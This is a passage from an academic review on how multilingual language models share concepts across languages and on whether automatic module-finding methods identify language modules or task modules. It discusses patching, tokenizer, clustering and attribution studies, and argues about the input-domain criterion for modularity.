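Real states are less tidy than the two-coordinate example. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and found the ten directions that separate the languages' average states. If translation only added a constant offset, these directions would capture nearly all of the difference between a problem's state and its translation's. On a second set of problems, they captured the least slightly past the middle of each model, between 24% and 45%. So more than half of the difference at that depth is not a constant offset. It may include differences in wording, tokenization and how the model represents the problem.

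They then removed the ten directions and tried to identify the language again. A classifier trained on the original states did much worse on the edited ones. At the layers with the lowest captured share, its accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, where guessing would give 9%. But a new classifier trained on the edited states was still over 99.7% accurate, so removing the ten directions clearly did not erase the language information. Some of the remaining signal may be an offset that points a slightly different way in the new set, because the directions came from different problems.

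In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) weakened language-specific directions in the middle layers of ten models and restored them in the later layers. Average accuracy on multilingual mathematics rose in every model, by between 0.5 and 3.5 points. This suggests that the models' mathematical work doesn't depend much on these directions in the middle layers.

The model might also do better because it switches to a stronger language. Punglia and colleagues checked this on Qwen2.5-7B by scoring the answer and its language separately.

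| Edit | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| ten directions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| one direction, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The edit with the highest accuracy made many answers come out in the wrong language. Replacing the worked examples in the prompt with Chinese ones raised this model's accuracy by 3.4 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the strength of the edit for each language and reported no such loss for this model, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But the larger edit disrupted the choice of output language without harming the mathematics, as we would expect if the middle layers mostly pass language information along for later layers to use.

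### When sharing appears during training

All of these tests used finished models, so they don't show whether a model begins with separate French and German concepts and merges them later, or shares them almost from the start. Körner and colleagues repeated their patching experiment with averaged concepts on 26 snapshots from EuroLLM's training. In most language pairs, patching worked about as well as ordinary translation, or better, from early snapshots on, which suggests that sharing began early. States from a task that only copied English words had no strong advantage early in training, which is evidence against an English concept space that other languages join later.

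*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that sharing across languages started more slowly in BLOOM. After about six billion tokens of training (the snapshot labelled 6B), many grammatical features still worked for only one language. For example, English had its own feature for the main verb. The features that already worked across languages mostly detected punctuation. As training continued, many of the single-language features merged.

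The two accounts are compatible, because EuroLLM's first snapshot came after about 48 billion tokens and could easily have missed a separate stage. Early changes are easy to miss this way. In Apertus, another multilingual model that Körner and colleagues examined, patching already worked by the first public snapshot, after 210 billion tokens, and hardly improved afterwards. The two accounts also rest on different measurements, one of nouns and the other of grammar.

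Early shared concepts were also imprecise. Native speakers classified the wrong answers that patching produced and found that most were related to the right answer, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". In the last tenth of training, exact answers became more common, while the share of synonyms stayed about the same. By then, the developers had switched from translations paired mainly with English to texts aligned across many languages. Ordinary translation improved too, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues attribute much of this to the aligned texts, but the developers had also greatly increased the share of books, Wikipedia and other high-quality text, which may have contributed.

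### Tokenizers and shared facts

The tokenizer also affects where sharing begins. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 one-billion-parameter models, each on either one language or English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. Every tokenizer had 64,000 entries, shared among 419, 20, five or two languages. A tokenizer covering fewer languages had room for more whole words and larger fragments from each.

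Alignment here is the share of sentences that were more similar to their own translation than to any other candidate. For English and German, it reached 90% at layer 13 of 16 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one. The test only compares sentences across the two languages, so a perfect score is possible even with a constant offset between their representations. A layer can therefore match translations well even when a probe can still identify the language from it.

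Similar vectors don't establish shared parts, so von Rad and colleagues also removed neurons. For each fact that a model knew in both languages, they found the 100 feed-forward neurons that mattered most in each language. They then measured how much removing either set lowered the log-probability of the correct answer in the target language:

transfer rate = (d_cross − b_cross) / (d_own − b_own)

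Here d_own is the drop after removing the target language's neurons for the fact, and d_cross is the drop after removing the other language's neurons for it. The two b terms are the drops after removing neurons for a different fact. A rate of 1 means the other language's neurons matter as much as the target language's own, and 0 means they matter no more than neurons for an unrelated fact.

Suppose removing the Arabic neurons raises the loss by 9 nats, removing the English ones raises it by 6, and removing those for an unrelated fact raises it by 5 in either case. The rate is then (6 − 5)/(9 − 5) = 0.25. Without subtracting the 5 nats, it would be 6/9 ≈ 0.67, mostly because of neurons that help the model recall facts in general. This correction matters in practice too, since removing an unrelated fact's neurons raised the loss by 3 to 7 nats in the actual models, compared with less than 0.02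 for random neurons.

The rate was 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic with the 419-language tokenizer, and 0.56 and 0.33 with the two-language tokenizers. Chinese showed little systematic change. Facts are thus partly shared across languages, and how much depends on the choice of tokenizer, which has nothing to do with meaning. Models with better tokenizers also predicted text better, but when models that predicted text equally well were compared, about half to two thirds of the tokenizer's effect on sharing remained.

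Models that shared more between languages did not benefit more from the second language. Von Rad and colleagues compared bilingual models with single-language models that had seen the same amount of the target language. Adding English helped French, made little difference to German, and harmed Arabic and Chinese. The choice of tokenizer changed the average effect of adding English by less than a percentage point. Languages that use the same neurons can compete for them, so a lack of benefit is weak evidence that two languages have separate modules.

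### English concepts after training on a second language

If the middle layers had separate parts for English, adding Chinese to the training text should leave English concepts mostly unchanged. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) compared 40 small models with the same architecture and tokenizer. Some were trained only on English, and others on English and one of eight other languages.

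Separately trained models use different coordinates, so Mukherjee and colleagues first rotated one model's states to match the other's on 3,000 common English words. They then placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts. For example, they measured where "wedding dress" falls between "white" and "red". If its coordinate is 0.7 in one model and 0.4 in the other, the gap is 0.3. They averaged these gaps and subtracted the average gap between English-only models that differed only in their random starting values.

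The bilingual models disagreed with the English-only ones by more than this baseline for all eight languages. This held whether the two models had seen the same amount of English or had the same total training. The excess was already there at the first snapshot, after 500 training steps, and on average it was largest in the middle layers. The same concept could move in opposite directions depending on the second language.

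We would expect this if English and the second language share weights in the middle layers. It also suggests that the shared concepts aren't universal, since they depend on which languages the model learned. But the result depends on the measure. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared each concept's 25 nearest neighbours instead, the excess was smaller in the transformer layers (0.015) than in the input embeddings (0.029). They trained only one model per bilingual condition and didn't test whether the shifts change the text the models generate. They also didn't compare adding a second language with adding English text on very different subjects, which might also move the concepts.

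### A general tendency or a product of the data

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, looked for sharing between English and Mandarin without assuming that a concept is a single direction. They clustered token states from both languages and treated each cluster as a concept, whatever its shape. For 5,000 translated sentence pairs, they computed how each sentence's tokens were distributed over the clusters and added up the overlap:

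shared mass = Σ min(p_en, p_zh), over all clusters

As a baseline, they repeated the calculation after shuffling the Mandarin sentences. The excess is the difference between the two results, averaged over layers.

| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Excess | Layer with the largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 2 |
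| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 10 |

In GPT-2, which trained mostly on English, the excess is close to zero. It is higher in the multilingual models, especially Qwen3, but does not grow with model size within the Qwen3 family. Specht and colleagues take this as evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on similar representations as they improve. But GPT-2 learned little Mandarin, so it had few Mandarin concepts to share. The result shows that a model needs training in a language to share concepts between that language and another, but it leaves open whether a model could learn both languages well and keep them separate.

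The depth of the peaks is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In the Llama and Qwen3 models, the excess is largest in roughly the first quarter of the layers. The method may partly explain this, because a clustering algorithm can put translations into separate clusters when languages differ by a large offset, even if their content coordinates match. The share of tokens that the algorithm could assign to any cluster also fell with depth, from about 65% to 40%. Still, these results don't support a shared region centred on the middle layers.

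The best evidence for a general tendency comes from models that never trained together. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used small models that had each learned a single language from separate text. For each pair of models, they looked for one rotation that maps the first model's states onto the second's:

minimise ‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

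The rows of X and Y are the two models' states for translated sentences, and W is the rotation. A rotation preserves every distance and angle within X, so W can't create a match between two differently arranged sets of states. On new sentences, the rotated state was nearest to the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation.

Zhou and colleagues also copied the English model's rotated state for a country into the German model, which raised the probability of that country's capital in 85% of cases. States from the German model itself raised it in 98% of cases, and random vectors did so about half the time. A rise in probability is a weaker result than a changed answer, but the researchers derived the rotation from ordinary sentences and didn't adjust it for this task.

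The models' states became more similar with more training text, so similar arrangements of concepts seem to be a general result of learning languages well. But a French model and a German model share no parts, so they are separate language modules however similar their geometry is. Similar arrangements may make it easier for a jointly trained model to use the same parts for different languages, but whether it does depends on its training data and tokenizer.

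This matters most for poorly represented languages. In EuroLLM, translation accuracy followed a language's share of the training text, which ranged from 50% for English in the main phase to about 1% for Estonian and Finnish. Swahili, Welsh and Cantonese were not in the data. The model largely failed on the first two but translated Cantonese fairly well, probably because it is similar to Mandarin. Patching also helped less when the output was Russian than when it was Chinese or English, which suggests that languages with less text have weaker connections to the shared concepts. Two other findings are consistent with this: the Arabic failures occurred in models trained on 90% or 70% English but not 50%, and routing was closer to English routing for languages a model reads well.

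The languages themselves probably don't prevent models from sharing parts across them. When Zhou and colleagues compared an English model with models trained only on Swahili, Tagalog, Uzbek or Amharic, the two models' states were much more similar for translations than for mismatched sentences. The gap was about as large as for French and Chinese, except for Amharic, where it was somewhat smaller. If Swahili has few shared parts in a multilingual model, the cause may therefore be too little training text or a poor tokenizer. A researcher who mapped modules in that model could mistake the lack of sharing for a property of Swahili.

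## What automatic module finders would return on multilingual text

Most of the experiments so far began with labels. The researchers knew which sentences were in Swahili or which prompts asked for an antonym, and looked for parts of the model that matched. A label-agnostic method needs no labels, but it still isn't neutral, because its rule for grouping parts favours one criterion or the other. (A router is a built-in module finder of this kind, and its rule sorts tokens by the vectors that reach it.)

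### Similar responses and similar effects

Lange and colleagues compared such rules in 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. For every pair of units i and j in a layer, they calculated four kinds of similarity over a set of test images:

covariance = |cov(hᵢ, hⱼ)|

input sensitivity = |mean of ∇ₓhᵢ · ∇ₓhⱼ|

output sensitivity = |mean of ∂y/∂hᵢ · ∂y/∂hⱼ|

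loss curvature = |mean of ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i, x is the image, y is the list of ten output scores and L is the network's error. The first two measures are input-side. Two units have high covariance if their activations rise and fall together across images, and high input sensitivity if the same small pixel changes affect both. The other two measures are output-side. Two units have high output sensitivity if a small change to either one shifts the ten scores in the same pattern, and high loss curvature if the effect of one on the error depends on the value of the other. Each measure also has a normalised version, making eight in all.

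To turn similarities into clusters, they searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score Q, a measure from network science:

Q = Σ (w_c − a_c²), over all clusters c

The term w_c is the share of all similarity that lies between two units of cluster c, and a_c is the share that belongs to the cluster's units when each pair's similarity is split equally between its two members. We would expect w_c to equal a_c² by chance. Suppose four units form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair and 0.1 between units of different pairs. Treating each pair as a cluster gives w_c = 0.4 and a_c = 0.5 for both, so Q = 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Putting all four units in one cluster gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0.

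The gap between input-side and output-side clusters mentioned in the background section was present even in 500 untrained networks, and training narrowed it slightly. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the measures themselves, and an algorithm can return the kind of clusters it is designed to find from a network that has learned nothing. Lange and colleagues also acknowledge that recognising digits may not have a modular solution. A high Q isn't proof of separate functions either, because dropout, the training technique that raised Q most, did so mainly by making units near-copies of one another.

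An input-side measure doesn't necessarily produce the same modules as the input-domain criterion. In the imaginary six-unit network from the background section, the English detector and the English writer have a covariance of 1/3 over the four prompts. The English and French detectors always have opposite values, so their covariance is −1/3, which becomes 1/3 when the measure takes the absolute value. Each operation unit has a covariance of 0 with all four language units. Q is therefore highest (12/49, or about 0.24) when the detectors and writers for both languages form one cluster and the antonym and synonym units form another. The algorithm would return a language module and an operation module, but no separate English or French module.

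### Grouping neurons and texts by co-activation

Yu and colleagues designed a method for whole language models that comes closer to the input-domain criterion. They run a collection of texts through the model and record a table A, in which A(u, s) is the average size of neuron u's activation on text s, standardised for each neuron. The algorithm then divides the neurons and the texts into K modules at the same time. Module k consists of a set of neurons Uₖ and a set of texts Sₖ, and every neuron and every text belongs to exactly one module. The algorithm looks for the division with the highest value of ξ · B:

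ξ = Σₖ Σ A(u, s) / Σₖ |Uₖ||Sₖ|, with u in Uₖ and s in Sₖ

B = K / Σₖ (1 / |Uₖ||Sₖ|)

The first quantity, ξ, is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module. The second, B, favours modules of similar size, because without it the algorithm tends to return one huge module and several tiny ones. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, moves each neuron in turn to the module that raises the score most, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

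We can apply this objective to the six-unit network by hand, with K = 2 and raw activations of 0 and 1. If we divide the prompts by language, the English detector and writer join the module with the two English prompts, and the French detector and writer join the one with the two French prompts. Each of these four units is active on both prompts in its module, so it contributes 2. The antonym and synonym units are each active on one prompt in each language, so each contributes 1 in either module. With three units in each module, the total is 10 out of a possible 12.

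If the prompts are divided by operation, the antonym and synonym units contribute 2 each and the four language units contribute 1 each, for a total of 8 out of 12. B is 6 for both divisions, so the full score is 5 for the division by language and 4 for the division by operation. No other division into two modules scores higher than the division by language.

The antonym unit therefore ends up in one of the language modules. The choice of module is arbitrary, since swapping the antonym and synonym units leaves the score unchanged. Putting both units in the English module would also leave ξ unchanged, but B would fall to about 5.3. The balance requirement thus puts one operation unit in each language module, although neither operation is specific to a language.

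Now suppose the network has a middle layer with two language detectors and four operation units, two for antonyms and two for synonyms.

| Units | Prompts divided by language | Prompts divided by operation |
|---|---|---|
| two detectors, two operation units, two writers | 10/12 | 8/12 |
| two detectors, four operation units | 8/12 | 10/12 |
| both sets together | 18/24 | 18/24 |

The order is reversed in the middle layer, where the algorithm groups the antonym units across languages and assigns each language detector to an operation. Standardising the activations changes the first row to 8/12 and 4/12 and the second to 4/12 and 8/12, so the preferred divisions stay the same. The unit counts are invented, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that the same objective can return languages in one layer and operations in another, depending on which kind of unit is more common.

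The last row of the table shows why depth matters. Yu and colleagues pool the neurons of all layers and divide the texts only once, so their method can't sort the texts by language for the outer layers and by task for the middle ones. In the invented network, pooling the two sets of neurons produces a tie. In a real model, the more numerous kind of neuron would tend to determine how the texts are divided, and the algorithm would have to assign the remaining neurons to the resulting modules.

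Yu and colleagues ran the method on three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They used 7,000 instructions to find the modules and another 1,400 to test them, drawn equally from seven categories such as coding, mathematics, writing and translation. They then had a language model describe each module from the texts that activated it most. Many of the descriptions name a subject or a task, such as algorithmic programming or creative writing. But in one division into five modules, the module called "Non-English Language Content" contained questions, translation requests and text completion, which had little in common except that they were mostly not in English.

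When the 3B model was divided into ten modules, a non-English module had many neurons in the early and late layers but very few in the middle, as we would expect if languages share the middle layers. The algorithm had no language labels, which makes this result more interesting than finding neurons that prefer French by searching for them. The evidence is still weak because the instructions were not translations of one another, so the module may partly reflect differences in task between the English and non-English texts. The algorithm also assigns each text to only one module, so a French mathematics problem can belong to the non-English module or the mathematics module, but not both.

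The numerical tests don't resolve this. The method clearly beat ordinary clustering algorithms on ξ · B, but it was built to maximise that quantity. In another test, a simple classifier identified a text's category from the average activation of each of ten modules in the 7B model. It was 75% accurate with the method's modules and 73% accurate with those of the best alternative. Yu and colleagues didn't switch off the modules to see what stopped working. They assume that a strongly active neuron has a large effect on how the model processes a text, which is the assumption that separates input-side from output-side methods.

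Co-activation can also separate a language from a word's meaning if it is measured across the tokens of a prompt instead of averaged over them. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B prompts for translating 11 English words into Spanish, French and German. They linked features in neighbouring layers if their activations correlated above 0.9 across a prompt's tokens, then treated each connected group as a candidate component. The word to translate and the name of the target language appear at different positions in the prompt, so their features have different activation patterns.

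The researchers tested the components by suppressing one and amplifying another. Replacing the target-language component made the model translate into the new language in 98% of cases on average, and replacing the word component made it translate the new word in 75%. The word components typically began in the first layer, while the language components were concentrated in later ones. These modules are useful, but the language components correspond to the language requested for the output. The instructions were always in English, so the experiment doesn't show whether a French prompt would activate the same word components. The researchers also had to choose and combine several components for each word and language, so the grouping was only partly automatic.

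### Grouping neurons by their influence on the prediction

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, built a finder around effects on the output. For each prompt, they estimate how much each feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B affects the model's most likely next token ŷ:

a = |h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation at the last position of the prompt. A neuron scores highly only if it is active and the prediction is sensitive to its activation. For each of ten million prompts, the method keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer. It then links two neurons if they appear together among the top neurons much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. An algorithm for finding densely connected groups divides this network of links into communities of at most 128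 neurons, at six levels of fineness.

Each community must then pass three tests on new prompts. Removing the community must change the prediction substantially, and so must removing nearly all the feed-forward neurons in the tested layers. In the third test, the only neurons left in those layers are the community and a few others that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, and the prediction must stay nearly the same. The researchers measure each change as the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero if the two are identical. They require a divergence of at least 0.7 in the first two tests and at most 0.2 in the third.

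For example, a community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". When Shilov and colleagues removed all six on prompts that end in "an", the median divergence was 4.99, compared with only 0.053 when they removed almost everything else in those layers. Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect because the others could compensate, so an output-side method that switched off neurons one at a time would have missed the group.

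Communities passed all three tests for at least one layer on 10.3% of the new prompts, and for at least four layers on 8.7%. The method therefore leaves about 90% of prompts without even a partial explanation, either because the relevant computation involves too many neurons or because the search failed to find the group. In a smaller comparison with one million discovery prompts, communities covered 9.9% of prompts, compared with 2.9% for communities with shuffled members.

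The same comparison tested input-side scores against output-side scores. When Shilov and colleagues selected neurons by activation alone and kept the rest of the procedure the same, coverage fell to between 2.5% and 2.7%, no better than shuffling. The three tests measure effects on the output, so they favour neurons selected for those effects. Even so, the result is evidence against treating high activation, as Yu and colleagues do, as a sign of high influence.

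Most of the communities correspond to small operations. About 42% complete common phrases and 20% suppress particular words, while only 9% promote the vocabulary of a topic such as football. One community supports multiplication in written sums, prime factorisations and conversions from kilometres to miles. The addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku also performed one operation in several kinds of text.

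In the six-unit network, every active unit influences the answer. The English detector and the English writer appear together on two prompts, more than the one that chance predicts from how often each appears, so this rule links them. The antonym unit and the English detector appear together on one prompt, as chance predicts, so the rule doesn't link them. The antonym unit stays on its own instead of joining a language's group.

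| Rule | Detectors, operation units and writers | Middle layer with four operation units |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance and Q (Lange and colleagues) | all language units; all operation units | both detectors; all operation units |
| Co-activation (Yu and colleagues) | English pair and one operation unit; French pair and the other | antonym pair and one detector; synonym pair and the other |
| Links above chance (Shilov and colleagues) | English pair; French pair; operation units alone | antonym pair; synonym pair; detectors alone |

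All three rules receive the same zeros and ones, so the differences in this table come from how they group units, not from whether they measure inputs or outputs. Whether opposite responses count as similar, and whether every unit must join a module, can matter as much as the choice of criterion. The criteria would give different results for a unit that was active on every French prompt but didn't affect the answers. Yu and colleagues' objective would add it to the French module, while attribution would give it a score of zero and leave it out.

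We can't tell from the published results whether Llama's communities are shared across languages. The main text sources were two English collections and English Wikipedia. Shilov and colleagues added about 99,000 prompts in French, German, Spanish and Russian and 29,000 at points where a text changes language, but these made up only about 1% of the total. Their labelling scheme also follows the subtask criterion. It reserves a category for grammar or script with no English counterpart, such as German articles that depend on case. If the same mechanism exists in English, the labeller must classify the community by what it does and may note the language only as a secondary label.

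### Dividing the weights instead of the neurons

All of these methods start from units that may already be mixtures of several functions. Parameter decomposition avoids this by dividing the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W approximately as a sum of very simple matrices, or subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

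The vector V_c determines which input direction a subcomponent reads, and U_c determines what it writes. Training optimizes for a set of subcomponents in which as few as possible are needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the others must also leave the output intact, even when the combination is chosen to change the output most. This is an output-side method, because a subcomponent counts as needed only if the model's output depends on it.

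In attention layers, the subcomponents typically spanned several heads. If this holds in larger models, a head that several languages share may contain parts of more than one function, so the overlap between sets of heads would measure shared computation only roughly. So far, Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method to a model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A model this shallow might have no distinct shared middle even with multilingual training, since Harrasse and colleagues found little difference between layers in their own four-layer models.

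### An experiment on parallel text

No published study appears to have run one of these automatic finders on the same content in several languages and compared the clusters layer by layer. Some studies come close. Shilov and colleagues took some of their language-switch prompts from translated parliamentary debates, but only to study the first token after the switch. Harrasse and colleagues compared clusters of features on the same short prompts in five languages. Arora and colleagues traced neurons on antonym prompts in nine languages, but sorted them by language and concept labels. They describe clustering as a remaining problem, and their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates it by grouping neurons with similar attribution profiles.

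*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* uses a standard clustering technique to group languages separately for each neuron, but it doesn't group the neurons themselves.

The missing experiment would need texts that present the same content in every language. If the mathematics problems were mostly in English and the stories mostly in French, a division by language would look the same as a division by subject. The set should also include related languages with different scripts, and one language in two scripts, because the neurons Verma and colleagues examined responded more to script than to language.

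The researcher would run a finder on all the texts together, one layer at a time and without language labels, then use the labels to check whether each layer's clusters correspond to language or content. If the middle layers are shared, the texts should cluster by language near both ends of the model and by content in between. The researcher would need to try several values of K, the number of modules, because a finder may be more likely to group the texts by language when K equals the number of languages.

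This test could still mislead in the middle layers, because Martins and Dunn found that those layers keep enough information to identify the language. If many neurons each carry a little of that information, a co-activation method might sort the texts by language even though other neurons serve the same function in every language. The researcher should also run the finder on each language separately. Language is then constant, so neurons can only be grouped by content, and the researcher can compare the groups found in French with those found in German.

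Lange and colleagues used a measure that suits such comparisons. It is near 0 for unrelated groupings and near 1 if one grouping largely predicts the other. If an antonym unit serves both languages, it should join similar groups in both runs. If the model has separate French and German neurons for the same job, each will be active in only one run. Comparing only the neurons active in both languages would hide this, so the researcher would also have to report how many neurons were excluded. Comparing runs on two separate halves of the French text would show how much agreement to expect without a change of language, and repeating the comparison on an untrained model would show how much agreement the algorithm produces by itself.

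For output-side methods, the prompts must also have equivalent next words across languages. Otherwise, the experiment might compare neurons that produce a French article with neurons that produce an English noun. Short prompts like the antonym questions would work, although they cover a narrow range of content. The final step would be to remove a cluster found only with French prompts and test the model in German. If a French antonym cluster is part of a shared mechanism, removing it should also make the model fail at German antonyms, while leaving its performance on German synonyms and ordinary German sentences mostly unchanged.

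## Does the case refute the input-domain criterion?

Nobody has run that experiment, but the existing evidence already supports an argument against the input-domain criterion:

1. Languages are distinct input domains.
2. The input-domain criterion puts parts into one module if the same domain recruits them, and into separate modules if different domains do.
3. In the middle layers, several languages recruit largely the same parts and need them to produce the right answers.
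4. So, with languages as the domains, the criterion draws no boundaries within those layers.
5. The subtask criterion does draw boundaries there, such as one between the parts that help find opposites and the parts that help find synonyms.
6. So the input-domain criterion misses real modules.

Premise 3 requires that different languages activate the same parts and that the model's answers depend on those parts. Shared activation alone can't establish this, because a unit that is active on commas in every language may contribute nothing to the answers. Patching whole states can't establish it either, since separate French and German neurons could write the same vector. The best support comes from feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, neuron tracing in Llama 3.1 and expert routing. Premise 5 has less support, mainly the finding that English synonym features made Haiku produce synonyms instead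 of opposites in French and Chinese.

### The strong and the weak conclusion

The argument could establish a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that the input-domain criterion fails at some depths, because it may find language modules near the input and output but misses the module boundaries in the middle layers. The strong conclusion is that the criterion is wrong about what a module is, and that when it gives the right groups, it does so only because inputs and subtasks happen to coincide.

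The premises lead directly to the weak conclusion only, because they consider just one way of dividing inputs into domains:

weak: for languages as the domains, there is a depth at which the criterion misses modules

strong: for every acceptable set of domains, there is a depth at which the criterion misses modules

Even the weak conclusion rules out a French module that runs through the whole model. It matters much less to researchers who use the criterion to find candidates for ablation quickly, since they mainly have to check each depth separately. To reach the strong conclusion, we would also have to rule out every other reasonable choice of domains, starting with the most obvious.

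### Subject matter as the domain

In everyday usage, a domain is a topic such as medicine or law, and a language is not a topic. A defender of the criterion can therefore reject premise 1. A French recipe and its English translation are both about cooking, so the criterion would predict that they use the same parts of the model. Sharing across languages would then be evidence for the criterion.

Theorists of the human mind have had a similar dispute. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, distinguished horizontal faculties, which perform one function on any subject, from vertical faculties, which each have their own subject. A horizontal faculty of judgement would distinguish weight from mass in physics and torts from misdemeanours in law. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, accepted only vertical faculties. He held that there was no general memory, and that musical aptitude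 had its own memory for music, mathematical aptitude its own memory for numbers, and so on. If the domains are subjects, the input-domain criterion picks out vertical faculties, and the subtask criterion can also pick out horizontal ones.

Fodor suggests that a mechanism is probably horizontal if people use it both to identify wildflowers and to balance a chequebook. Haiku's addition feature closely matches this description, since the model uses it in sums, astronomical tables and academic citations. Defining domains by subject instead of language therefore avoids one counterexample, but the addition feature becomes another. Subject modules are also hard to find in ordinary models. Armstrong and colleagues found clear language neurons but no neuron with a strong preference for one group of academic subjects.

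The best evidence for the objection comes from Bandarkar and colleagues, who found that the routing of mathematical and medical texts differs most from that of general English text in the middle layers. If subjects are the real domains, this is where their modules should be. However, they use the same set of school mathematics problems both to represent the mathematical domain and to identify the "task experts". These problems share a task as well as a subject, since the model has to turn a short story into a calculation and carry it out. Fodor points out that we can ask whether a faculty crosses domains only if we can identify the domains independently of the faculties, which the mathematics problems don't let us do.

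The steering experiment is weak evidence that sharing a task helps more than sharing a subject alone. The mathematics experts came from problems of the same kind as the test, whereas the medical experts came from texts that resembled the medical test only in their broad subject. In all three models, steering towards the mathematics experts raised average accuracy more than steering towards the medical experts did. The evidence is weak because the two tests also differ in format and difficulty.

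To settle this, a researcher would have to vary subject and task independently. The prompts could ask for a drug dose, the definition of a medical term, the amount of flour for a larger cake and the definition of a cooking term. The researcher would then remove the middle-layer parts that distinguish medicine from cooking. If the model failed both medical tasks but could still do both cooking tasks, it would have subject modules, and the criterion would work in the middle layers after all. If only the removal of parts that distinguish calculations from definitions had selective effects, subjects would be no better than languages as domains for defining modules.

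### Reading and writing a language as subtasks

The two criteria may not be rivals. Recognising that a text is French and expressing an idea in French are both subtasks, so the subtask criterion can also count the language-specific parts near both ends of the model as modules. The input-domain criterion then identifies no modules that the subtask criterion doesn't.

There is good evidence that writing a language is a separable subtask. Removing Qwen3's late French experts changed the language of its answers without making them less accurate. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports a similar but less clear result for Type-2 neurons, which move the model's internal representations towards those of the output language. When the researchers switched off the top 1,000 of these neurons in Llama 3 8B, the model often produced gibberish. In some cases, though, it gave a coherent, relevant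 answer in another language, usually one that was related or had a similar script, such as English for Italian questions and Chinese for Japanese ones.

A defender of the input-domain criterion can try to save it by widening the notion of a domain. In *Modularity in Cognition*, Barrett and Kurzban (2006) let a domain be any class of inputs that can be told apart by their form. The logical rule modus ponens, which takes us from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", works on any subject, so most people would call it general. Barrett and Kurzban argue that it has a narrow domain, if–then statements. By the same reasoning, the domain of an antonym unit is requests for an opposite, so the criterion can identify the unit after all.

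The input-domain criterion is especially easy to apply if a part's input is the vector it reads rather than the text. Barrett and Kurzban compare modules to enzymes, which all have access to the same pool of molecules but act only on those that fit. The residual stream is a similar pool. A simple neuron with input weights w and threshold b is active whenever w · h > b, where h is the vector it reads. We could call the set of vectors that activate the neuron its domain.

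But then every neuron has a domain, however varied its effects. Barceló Aspeitia, Eraña and Stainton (2010), in *The Contribution of Domain Specificity in the Highly Modular Mind*, make this complaint about theories of the human mind, since it is trivially true that any mechanism responds only to whatever it responds to. They distinguish eight more precise meanings of "domain-specific", depending on whether the restriction is on the form or the content of information, and whether it applies to what triggers a mechanism, what it operates on, what it consults or what it provides. They argue that for a mechanism to be restricted in what it provides is just for it to have a specialised function.

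Definitions of a domain can easily shift between inputs and outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) quotes Fodor's explanation of domain specificity, which mentions the "range of questions" a device answers and, in brackets, the range of inputs it analyses. The two usually match, but they differ in translation. When a model translates English into French, it reads English and must answer in French. A component that writes French is active during this task, so it belongs to French by its output and to English by the text it is active on.

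We could try to settle the dispute by defining "module". Coltheart (1999), in *Modularity and cognition*, calls a system modular if and only if it is domain-specific. Barrett and Kurzban define modules by functional specialisation and treat specific input requirements as a consequence of it. Someone who adopts Coltheart's definition, with languages as the domains, can accept that the criterion gives no boundaries in the middle layers and conclude that those layers contain no modules. No experiment could prove them wrong, but the definition wouldn't help them predict what happens when they remove part of the model.

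Butterfill (2007), in *What Are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, illustrates the problem with lost rats, which appear to find their bearings from the shape of their surroundings and ignore other useful cues. If "module" only means a process with restricted access to information, attributing this behaviour to a module does little more than label it. The same is true of calling a group of neurons a French module because French text activates it. The label becomes informative only if it predicts something we didn't use to choose the neurons, such as which answers the model will get wrong without them.

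The subtask criterion has to meet the same standard. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science recounts an old complaint that psychologists explained the capacity to reason by positing a faculty of reason, which only redescribes the capacity. The name "antonym module" explains no more if a researcher gives it to whatever parts impair antonym production when disabled, without saying what those parts do. But describing modules by subtask can at least distinguish a French detector from a French writer, even though both respond to the same ordinary French prompts. The input-domain criterion can make that distinction only by defining the writer's domain as states ready to be expressed in French, and finding those states requires knowing what the writer does.

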